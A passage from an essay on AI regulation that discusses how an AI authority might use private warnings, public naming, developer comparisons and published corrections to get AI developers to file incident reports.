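Meta's refusal to sign may also weaken the AI Office's informal influence over the company. The office chairs a taskforce of signatories, so their staff regularly meet its officials and one another. In the nursing homes, reintegrative shaming worked only where such ties existed. Criticism from the AI Office might therefore matter less to Meta than to the companies in the taskforce, and the office may need to turn to formal requests and fines sooner.

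### What an authority should publish

A private warning that becomes public on a fixed date combines the advantages of private and public warnings. The authority could give a developer 14 days to file a missing report or explain why none is due, and publish the warning if it does neither. Managers could then protect the company's reputation by complying, or raise an honest objection before the public had taken sides. This approach suits a missing report with an innocent explanation. If a danger continues, the authority should warn the people at risk immediately.

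Officials should also answer the developer's objection. Valerie Braithwaite cites a re-analysis of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone else. Participants who began to question the orders early were more likely to refuse in the end, and the experimenter's failure to give reasons strengthened their case for refusing. They were right to refuse, and a developer that questions a demand may also be right.

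If all warnings stayed private, however, other developers would learn nothing from them, so the authority should at least publish how many it sends and what they concern. It should normally name a company only after establishing the breach. If it names an admired company sooner, people will give the company the benefit of the doubt and the authority may look unfair. The same publicity should do the company more damage once the breach is established.

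The authority must also choose between naming one offender and comparing all developers. According to Johnson (2022), naming only offenders makes more striking news, which the media are more likely to report, and makes other employers worry about their own reputations. A comparison makes it harder for a company to say that officials have singled it out. It also lets status-seeking managers compete for first place by obeying.

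A comparison of developers must not reward those that hide incidents. If the authority ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported, a company that reported 80 would look worse than one that hid all of its incidents. The authority could instead compare how punctually companies file their risk summaries, how quickly they answer formal questions and how many missing reports are found in random checks of their logs. If most developers did badly, the authority should publish the required standard next to the results, so that the rest do not conclude that lateness is normal.

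Finally, the authority should publish corrections as prominently as breaches. A notice might say that a developer failed to report an incident by 3 March, filed a full report on 20 March and passed a check of its monitoring in June. The entry should stay on the record, since a later breach would justify a harsher response, but it should clearly state that the matter is closed. If the correction weren't published, people who search for the company's name would find only the accusation, and its managers would have less reason to fix the problem.
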